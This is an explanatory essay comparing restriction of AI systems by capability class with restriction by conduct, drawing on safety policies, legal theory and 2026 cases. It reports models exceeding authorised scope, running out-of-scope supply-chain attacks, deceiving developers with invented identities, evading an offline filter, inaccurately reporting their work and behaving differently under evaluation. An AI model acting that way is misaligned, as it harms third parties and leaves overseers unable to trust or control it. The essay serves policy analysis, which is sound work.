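# Restricting AI Systems by Capability Class Rather Than by Conduct, and How Such Schemes Fail

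## What a capability class is and what restriction by class means

A capability class is a category of AI systems that a company or government defines by what the systems can do, regardless of what they have done. OpenAI, for example, uses a class called "Critical" for models with the most dangerous cybersecurity abilities. Restricting by class means limiting a system because tests place it in such a category. The developer might keep the system off the market, offer it only to customers after checking their identity and purpose, or run it only on isolated machines. Under restriction by conduct, someone limits a particular system because of what people saw it do, in a test or in ordinary use.

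Developers began writing class-based rules for themselves in 2023, and legislators have since borrowed the idea. Whether these rules work depends on details that are easy to confuse, starting with what each rule restricts.

### Model, system and deployment

The word "AI" covers several things that a restriction has to distinguish. One is the model, the trained core, which in practice is a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine how the model turns an input into an output.

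An AI system is a model together with whatever its developer has added to it, such as a web browser, other models, or filters on the text going in and out. A model alone can write an attack program, but a system that can also run code may test the program, correct it and try again. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recommended testing models both with and without these additions, because developers often build models into larger systems.

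Deployment means making a model available for use, either in a product or through an API, which lets other software send it requests. This includes internal use, such as a company's engineers writing code with an unreleased model. Shevlane and colleagues thought that internal deployment could also call for testing beforehand.

One model can be offered in two systems under very different terms. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a secondary guide. Fable 5.1, generally available since September 2026, declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other Claude models. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. If the description is right, both products have the same underlying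 ability, and the difference is who can use it.

Developers often rely on a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and outputs and flags or blocks the risky ones. Anthropic (2023) was already using one on its chat site and its API when it published its first safety policy. Despite its name, a safeguard classifier sorts requests rather than placing models in capability classes. A student who wants help with an essay and a thief who wants help with malware may be using the same model, in the same capability class, and the classifier is meant to let the student's request through and stop the thief's.

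A restriction can attach to a model's release, to access, or to the environment in which the model runs. Release decisions determine whether a model leaves the developer, and in what form. The form matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a developer hosting its own model can monitor how people use it, limit the rate of requests, cut off abusive customers, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on copies that other people run, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing the weights cannot recall them. The model's own refusals may not last either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

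Access restrictions leave the weights with the developer and limit who may use the model or what they may use it for. Both companies and governments can impose them. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank survey of AI law.

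Restrictions on the environment cover the machines, networks and tools around a running model, and they can matter before any outsider has used it. Anthropic's 2023 policy explained why by separating deployment risks, which come from using a powerful model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. For example, a thief might steal the weights, or the model might escape during internal work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI adopted stronger isolation for untrusted code and tighter limits on network connections. It applied the strictest controls to Astra and other cyber-related work, because Astra models might reach the critical level of cybersecurity capability.

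### Two models held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Instead of releasing it generally, Anthropic gave access to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The model could find previously unknown flaws in software and write working exploits for them (programs that take advantage of a flaw) without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 per run. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it had found thousands of such flaws, across virtually every major operating system and browser. In the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, Anthropic said it withheld general release because of the large increase in capabilities.

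OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the other case. The company had allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, and the model sometimes acted outside its instructions and the limits of its test environment. Its existing evaluations had not caught the problem. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

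Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by class, because its reason for holding the model back would have applied to any model with the same abilities, including a perfectly obedient one. OpenAI's pause was a restriction by conduct. It applied to one model after that model had taken unwanted actions, and an equally capable model that had followed its instructions would have given OpenAI no such reason to pause. OpenAI eased the restriction after replaying the earlier situations and finding that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions.

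In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues drew the distinction that underlies these cases, between the extent to which a model is *capable* of causing extreme harm and its *propensity* to cause it. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. (A misaligned model is, roughly, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Someone who applies this rule assumes that a criminal gets hold of the model or that the model misbehaves, without predicting whether either will happen, and asks what would then be possible.

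The evidence for the two kinds of restriction overlaps. A model that gets past the limits of its test environment has misbehaved and has also shown that it can get past them, so bad conduct can be a reason to move a model into a higher class. Good conduct is much weaker evidence for a lower class, because a well-behaved model may still be very capable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both conduct and capability to explain the company's work on stronger safeguards. It points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and separately to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold.

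A third approach is to regulate by use. The EU's AI Act lists "high-risk" applications, and its duties for them depend on where a system is used. Shevlane and colleagues agreed that the setting matters but thought it insufficient, since a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a domain that looks harmless. A homework helper that can also design a pathogen would be an example.

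### From a test result to a class

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers set tasks that resemble steps towards some harm, such as finding a flaw in software, and record how well the model does. A model that declines a task or attempts it badly may still be able to do it, so testers also try to bring out its full ability through better prompting, extra training or added tools, a process called elicitation.

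A capability threshold is the stated level of ability at which a system enters a higher class. Under Anthropic's first policy, for example, the company would treat a model as showing early signs of autonomous self-replication if it reached a 50% aggregate success rate on a listed set of tasks. If the list had twenty equally weighted tasks and testers ran each once, a model would need to complete at least ten to reach the threshold.

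A capability class restricts a system only if crossing into it triggers a requirement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form as an if-then pair. If a measurable indicator of risk reaches its threshold, the developer's safeguards must reach a corresponding threshold. If they cannot, the developer should pause development or deployment until they can.

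### How the idea entered AI policy

By early 2023, ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release for the ability to spread and sustain themselves without human help. In May of that year, Shevlane and twenty co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a range of universities and institutes proposed using tests for dangerous abilities to help decide whether to train a model, whether and how to deploy it, and how tightly to secure it. They warned that models sometimes have abilities nobody has noticed yet, and that too much faith in a good result could lead a developer to deploy a risky model.

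Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, applied the idea to government regulation. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks) that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they wanted apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. To identify candidates at that stage, they suggested using the amount of computing that went into training as an easily measured proxy for dangerous capabilities. The assessed risk would then determine the terms of deployment, from no restriction to no deployment at all. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulators to use as it stood.

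Companies moved faster than governments. The Alignment Research Center had suggested that developers publish "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic was, by its own account, the first major AI company to do so. Version 1.0 of its policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program belonged at ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2, which covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about bioweapons that was too unreliable to be useful. ASL-3 covered models that showed low-level autonomous capabilities or to which access would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Models at higher levels required tighter security for their weights and stricter terms of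 deployment. Anthropic also pledged to pause or delay whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures, though the Future of Life Institute lists it among four leading developers that have since weakened or voided such pledges.

Anthropic acknowledged that the biological comparison is imperfect, because the top biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs concerned systems that nobody had built. The company therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to specify the ASL-4 tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Anthropic used "ASL-3" primarily as the name of a set of safety measures, and only colloquially for a model whose abilities call for them. A developer that applies the measures as a precaution, without having established that the model needs them, may therefore be using ASL-3 measures on a model that is not ASL-3.

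According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published safety policies of this kind by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. In July 2026, however, Future of Life Institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Legislators have followed. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are asked to define risk tiers by model capability, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use. CSIS reports that New York and Illinois have approved acts with a similar structure.

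### Where such a scheme can fail

The people who run such a scheme have to draw a line, place each system on the correct side of it, and keep the restricted systems restricted. A boundary is bad when the line is in the wrong place, so that the rule covers harmless systems (it is over-inclusive) or misses dangerous ones (it is under-inclusive). Misclassification happens when testers place a system in a lower or higher class than its capability warrants, even if the line is well drawn. A leak is any route by which a restricted system, or its capability, gets past the restriction, even if the boundary and the classification are both correct.

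## Choosing between class and conduct as the ground for restriction

Before drawing any boundary between classes, a developer or legislator has to decide whether to restrict systems by class or by conduct. The two approaches often lead to the same decision, but a class rule would restrict a very capable system with a clean record and leave alone a weaker one that keeps exceeding its instructions, while a conduct rule would do the reverse.

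### Why a rule might not wait for misconduct

The main argument for restricting by class is that the harm from a first offence may be irreversible. Nobody can recall stolen medical records, or an attack program that criminals have already copied. In such cases, restricting a system only after misconduct comes too late to prevent the harm.

A recent test shows how a class rule can apply where a conduct rule can't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave each model one goal, to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, and no hints about how to do it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they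 completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The result doesn't show that either model could reliably break into a well-defended company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Their success could still trigger a class rule straight away, but not a conduct rule, because the models were doing what AISI had asked.

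How much harm a conduct rule allows by waiting for a violation depends on how fast the harm builds up and how fast somebody intervenes. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around a filter intended to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would last 15.4 hours and do damage at an even rate, but defenders stop it after two and three-quarter hours. They would avert about 82% of the harm, but none of it if the attacker did all the damage in the first hour.

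Good conduct in a test may also be a poor guide to conduct in use. If a model commits no violations in *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true violation rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 violations in a million uses. This calculation assumes that use resembles the test, which it may not, particularly if the model can recognise a test.

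A model's conduct also depends on the task it is given. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, and some of them went beyond the limits of the exercise. OpenAI, which AISI told on 3 August, reported 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. AISI had made the tasks hard on purpose, and mistakes in the set-up sometimes led an agent (a model working alone over many steps) to conclude wrongly that it had no permitted way to succeed. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports AISI's view that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. AISI did not think this fully explained what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Still, a tester who sets only manageable tasks may give a good report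 to a model that will break the rules when a customer gives it an impossible one.

A model's obedience may offer no protection against people who misuse it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. This training protects servers that a researcher leaves out of scope, but not those that a criminal puts in scope, unless someone checks whether the user has permission to attack them. A class rule doesn't have this gap, because its premise is that people will misuse the model.

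### What a class rule gets wrong

The case for restricting conduct begins with the systems that a class rule wrongly restricts or wrongly leaves alone. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why every rule gets some cases wrong. One of his examples is a restaurant whose owner, after trouble with a customer's dog, puts up a sign reading "No dogs allowed". The rule is meant to spare diners annoyance. It is over-inclusive because it excludes quiet dogs that would bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it admits rowdy customers.

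The owner could inspect each dog and admit the quiet ones, but then the sign would no longer work as a rule. On Schauer's account, a rule makes a difference only if people follow it in at least some cases where it fails to serve its purpose. He thought this could still be worth doing, because people who judge case by case also make mistakes, and following a rule means accepting some known errors to avoid worse ones.

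Restricting AI systems by capability class uses ability as a proxy for harm, so it can block harmless uses and miss harmful ones. Both errors occur in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. OpenAI rates the model Critical and offers it only to selected customers. This restriction may prevent some harm, but it also keeps the model from other defenders who would use it for the same purpose, and the flaws they would have found remain unfixed for longer.

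Attackers may not need the restricted model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a complaint from some security researchers that OpenAI's limits on its tier for defenders leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. If they are right, the rule restricts harmless users of this class of model without reaching attackers who use models outside it.

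A class rating also gives little idea of which requests a system will carry out. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical. On RemoteExploitBench, which tests the ability to break into remote systems, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). A generation earlier, OpenAI likewise placed GPT-5.6 Sol and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber together in the lower High class, as The Next Web reported.

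Conduct rules also give developers a reason to improve their models' conduct. If the restriction depends on how often a model exceeds its instructions, a developer can get a looser one by training the model to exceed them less often. Under a pure class rule, that training would not loosen the restriction, and the developer would do better to keep the model just below the threshold or make it appear to be.

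Schauer's later book, *Profiles, Probabilities and Stereotypes* (2003), argues that judgements about individuals also rest on generalisations. Someone who expects a model to attack a forbidden server because it did so last week is generalising about models with that sort of record, and some of those models will be exceptions. This is a reason to doubt that restricting systems by conduct, unlike restricting them by class, means judging each one on its merits rather than by association.

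So the dispute is about which generalisation predicts harm better and how serious its errors are. Schauer distinguished generalisations with a statistical basis from those without one, and he held that the former could be reasonable even if most members of the group were exceptions. Suppose that 2% of the systems in a class would do serious harm, against 0.1% of those outside it. Membership in the class then multiplies the risk by twenty, even though 98% of its systems would do no serious harm. Whether this justifies restricting the whole class depends on how bad the harm is and how much people lose by going without the harmless systems.

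### Acting before harm or paying for it afterwards

Economists have studied a similar choice. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares two ways for a state to control a dangerous activity. The state can require precautions before anyone gets hurt, or let people act as they choose and make them pay for the harm they cause.

Shavell found that the choice between liability and regulation depended on four things. People who carry out an activity often know more than a regulator about its risks and about what precautions would cost, which favours liability. Administrative costs also favour liability, because courts have work to do only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone. The other two considerations favour regulation, since people have too little reason to be careful if they could not pay for all the harm or if they expect to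 escape a lawsuit, perhaps because victims cannot trace the harm to its source.

Liability can deter too little when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer has assets of 100 and a 2% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 20, but the developer can lose at most 100, so it expects to pay only 2. A precaution that costs 5 and removes the risk would be worthwhile for society, but a developer that considered only its own money would not buy it. If victims could trace the harm only half the time, the developer would expect to pay only 1.

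Shavell's considerations seem to support acting before the worst AI harms occur. A severe attack on infrastructure could cost more than any developer owns, and investigators may never learn which model the attackers used. Liability looks better for small and traceable harms, such as faulty code in a customer's product, especially since developers know far more about their models than any regulator does.

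Restriction by conduct differs somewhat from liability, however, because it can apply before any harm has occurred, as when a developer holds back a model that misbehaved in a simulation. It therefore falls somewhere between Shavell's two approaches. It is quicker than a lawsuit, but it depends on warning signs appearing in the model's behavior before the model does something terrible.

### A worked comparison

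A small model can show how these arguments trade off. Consider a class of systems and two policies: restricting all of them, or letting them all operate under monitoring and stopping the ones that misbehave. The model uses six quantities:

- *p* is the share of the class that would do harm
- *H* is the harm that each of those systems would do
- *B* is the benefit of each harmless system
- *d* is the share of harm that monitoring averts
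- *f* is the share of harmless systems that monitoring wrongly stops
- *l* is the share of harm that leaks past a class restriction

Restricting the class forfeits the benefit of every harmless system and still suffers the harm that leaks. The average cost per system is (1 − *p*)*B* + *plH*. Restricting by conduct forfeits the benefit only of the harmless systems that monitoring wrongly stops, but suffers all the harm that monitoring misses, so it costs (1 − *p*)*fB* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H*. Class is the better policy when its cost is lower, and collecting terms gives the condition:

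(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* < *p*(1 − *d* − *l*)*H*

The left side is what people lose when a class rule stops harmless systems that monitoring would have allowed. The right side is the extra harm the class rule prevents.

If *p* = 0.02, *H* = 1,000, *B* = 10, *f* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.5, and nothing leaks, the left side is 0.98 × 0.95 × 10 = 9.31 and the right side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10, so restricting by class is better. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real class of AI systems. If a tenth of the harm leaks past the restriction, the right side falls to 0.02 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 8, and restricting by conduct is better. The table gives the same results as totals for a hundred systems, 98 harmless and two harmful.

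| Policy | Benefit lost | Harm suffered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Restriction by conduct | 49 | 1,000 | 1,049 |
| Restriction by class, no leak | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Restriction by class, 10% leak | 980 | 200 | 1,180 |

Either policy is much better than doing nothing, but the choice between them is close. With these numbers, a leak of about 3.5% is enough to make restriction by conduct the better choice, and so is monitoring that averts 54% of the harm instead of 50%. A policymaker who could only estimate the inputs to within a few percentage points should not be confident about which policy is better.

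If *H* is 10,000 and everything else stays the same, restricting by class is better until the leak reaches about 45%. This illustrates the argument from irreversible harm, that even a rather leaky class restriction is worth having when the possible harm far exceeds the benefit. But once *d* and *l* add up to 1 or more, the right side is zero or negative, and restricting by class is worse however large *H* is. The restriction then lets through at least as much harm as monitoring would have missed, and it sacrifices the benefits as well.

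The model leaves out harmful systems outside the class, which favours the class rule, because a conduct rule might catch them and a class rule would not. It treats *p* as known, although a new kind of system has no track record from which to estimate it. It assumes that testers have classified every system correctly and that developers don't change their behaviour in response to the rule. It counts a system's full benefit and full harm, even where users could get much the same help from another tool. It also adds up harms as if systems failed independently, whereas thousands of copies of one AI model may share a flaw and fail together.

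### What tests of conduct have found

Until recently, there was little evidence on which to base a conduct rule for advanced models. Testers now measure how often a model exceeds its scope, meaning the targets and actions its instructions permit.

In one such test, published in September 2026, AISI put OpenAI models through a simulated security exercise and recorded whether they carried out supply-chain attacks on targets outside its scope. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote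 the instructions to say that only the listed local machines were in scope, the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is hard to score, because asking is better conduct than not asking, but treating a form reply as consent is a new kind of failure.

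AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the 29.2% reflects the model's inclinations in that setting, not what a customer would see. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may have behaved differently once it noticed signs that the environment was artificial. It still thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

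OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Cyber, the version of GPT-6 Astra that it trained for security work, look far better. The company's test gives a model a flaw to exploit and puts a decoy service, which is outside the permitted scope, within reach. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, without extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber violated the scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber had no violations.

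Better training may partly explain why one version of the model did so well when another did so badly, but the two tests also tempt a model in different ways, and OpenAI had prepared GPT-6 Cyber for something very like the temptation in its own test. According to Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber*, the decoy test was inspired by the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Vanguard USA, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, adds that the model's training included a simulation of that incident. A low score on the decoy test is therefore good evidence that the model has learned to resist this kind of temptation, but weaker evidence about supply-chain attacks or anything else it has not practised.

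OpenAI has conceded much of this. In a September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Fouad Matin, who leads its cybersecurity preparedness work, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Cyber that models changing their behaviour under evaluation remained a concern.

Anyone who restricts AI systems by conduct has to specify which conduct counts, because a model can behave better than its predecessor in one respect and worse in another. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model handled harmful requests, such as requests for help in planning violence or committing fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket, a software security company, objected in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch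 announcement had left out the independent findings about attacks, although the system card described them. Both sets of results could well be correct, since a developer can improve how a model refuses harmful requests while the model gets worse at staying within the limits of legitimate ones.

None of these rates can serve as *p* in the model above, because they are shares of test runs in settings designed to provoke misbehaviour, while *p* is the share of systems that would do serious harm in the world. They are more useful for comparing models in the same test, where the differences are large.

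### A model held back for its conduct

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in internal tests. The company had planned to release the model in October as part of ChatGPT and of Codex, its programming tool. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the work it was authorised to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

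Capability class cannot explain OpenAI's decision to withhold the new model. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity, the top class in its framework. If a Critical rating were enough to keep a model from the public, OpenAI would have withheld Astra too. Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal, likewise reports that the problem was not simply that the new model was more powerful.

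The reported tests suggest how a model can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, and described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. This fits what AISI saw in July, when agents with difficult objectives kept looking for solutions and found some that were out of bounds. A developer that trains for persistence will probably need more scope tests.

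OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to train the underlying model further for use in later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Restricting a model for its conduct has the advantage of leaving the developer something to fix. A developer can try to train a model not to go beyond its instructions, but it can hardly remove the model's ability to find software flaws without also removing much of what customers pay for.

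OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of the year. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new leading model. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is awkward because OpenAI had faulted GPT-6.1 Astra partly for how it communicated with users about its work, though leaving out an obstacle may be a lesser failing than misreporting one's actions. Jain's published remarks give no rate of violation at which a model fails, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or a slightly different one.

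### Regulating the developer instead

Some critics think both grounds regulate the wrong thing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that the law should apply to the companies that build the most advanced models, rather than be triggered by the properties of individual models. Legislators would identify these companies by something like their spending on AI research and development, and place duties on each company as a whole.

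The argument for regulating whole organisations rather than individual models rests partly on the weaknesses of the usual model-level triggers. Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, and changes in training methods make it cruder. A small company may cross a compute threshold with a single model, while a large developer's riskiest activities may have little to do with any particular product. Its research security and internal use of its own models, for example, concern the whole organisation.

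The incident of 20 September gives this view some support. The model was still in training, so rules about release would not have applied to it. The company's monitoring practice limited the damage by raising an alarm within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, presumably also because of company practice. A regulator who looked only at the model's test scores would have learned nothing about the monitoring or the delay in stopping the run.

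Spending is also a proxy, so Schauer's point applies to it too. A rule based on spending covers a large company whose models are harmless but misses a small group that removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model and uses it. Even under such a rule, someone must decide which of a covered developer's models need isolation and which can go on general sale, and capability and conduct are the obvious criteria.

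The developer-based view is therefore more convincing about whom the law should bind than about which systems it should restrict. California's Senate Bill 53 already combines the two kinds of trigger. It requires developers to describe capability thresholds only if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with affiliated companies, earned over $500 million in the previous year.

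### Letting class set the minimum and conduct tighten it

Restricting by class and restricting by conduct fail in different ways, so a scheme can use each to compensate for the other's errors. Testers first measure what a system can do and assign it to a class, which sets minimum restrictions that apply even if the system has never misbehaved. They then measure its conduct, and the developer continues to monitor it in use. If the system behaves badly, the developer adds restrictions, such as removing some of its tools, requiring human approval for certain actions, or cancelling the release.

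Good conduct does not reduce restrictions below the minimum, because it is weaker evidence than bad conduct. A single well-documented attack on a forbidden target proves that a model will sometimes do such a thing, but a thousand clean runs do not show what it will do in an untested setting.

OpenAI's practice comes close to this in places. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI explained that a model with such cybersecurity abilities needs safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The model's class therefore triggers safeguards before any bad conduct has occurred. GPT-6 Cyber has the best record of staying within scope among the models discussed here, and it remains available only to vetted customers. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on conduct and was not released.

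Shavell similarly showed, in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), that combining regulation with liability can be better than using either alone, and that the regulatory standard can then be lower than if it were used alone. The threat of liability leads some people to take more care than the standard requires, so the regulator need not set it high enough for the most dangerous cases. By analogy, the minimum restriction on a class of AI systems need not be a total ban if their conduct is also monitored.

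We can estimate the effect of combining the two policies by extending the earlier example. Suppose the class minimum is a partial restriction that preserves 60% of the benefit from harmless systems and blocks 80% of the harm. Monitoring then averts half of the remaining harm and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless systems, as before. For a hundred systems, the lost benefit is about 421 and the harm is 200, for a total of 621, compared with 980 for a class ban that stops all harm and 1,049 for conduct rules alone. These figures are also invented, and they assume that monitoring works as well on the harm that gets past the class restriction as on harm in general. It may not, because someone clever enough to evade the class restriction may also know how to evade monitoring. If monitoring caught none of the remaining harm, the total would rise to 821, which is still lower than the total for either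 policy alone.

A combined scheme can fail in ways that a simple one cannot. A developer might treat a good conduct score as a reason to relax the minimum, which would return the scheme to restriction by conduct. It might also set the minimum so high that conduct makes no practical difference, which would remove the incentive to improve. A vague standard of conduct is the more immediate danger. Developers publish capability thresholds in advance so they cannot change them after seeing a result, and the same reasoning applies to scope violations. A developer could commit in advance to withholding a model that exceeds its scope in more than, say, 1% of runs on a named test, and ask an outside body to write some of the tasks so the model cannot have trained on them.

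## Drawing the boundaries between classes

A scheme that sets minimum restrictions for each class needs boundaries so that developers can tell which class a system falls into. Rule-makers have based these boundaries on the amount of computing used to train a model, its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), a threat scenario such as a novice making a known pathogen, or its distance from the best existing model. None of the four criteria measures danger directly, and many rules combine two of them.

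### Training compute

The best-known compute boundary is in the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, regulators presume a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations). The developer must then notify the European Commission, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model in the class even if its training used less computation.

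A developer can work out in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using training compute to draw boundaries, but only as a first filter. They considered it the most suitable metric available for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They opposed using it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. Sara Hooker was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that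 the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. She pointed to small recent models that outperform much larger older ones.

How much Hooker's objection matters depends on what happens to a model that crosses the line. If the model only has to undergo tests, a line that catches too many models merely wastes some of the testers' time. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error even then, because nobody goes on to test it.

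That error becomes more likely as training methods improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10^24 operations, and regulators would no longer presume that the new model was risky. The Commission has the power to move the line. If it doesn't, the line can miss dangerous models and, as computing budgets grow, cover more and more models that are far behind the frontier.

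Developers can also arrange their training to stay below a threshold, as De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She regards compute as a screen for risk rather than a definition of it. The American proposals she discusses set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be in the class in the EU but not under those proposals.

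### Benchmark scores

A benchmark boundary depends on what a finished model can do, regardless of how much computing went into it. The US government adopted one in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models qualify.

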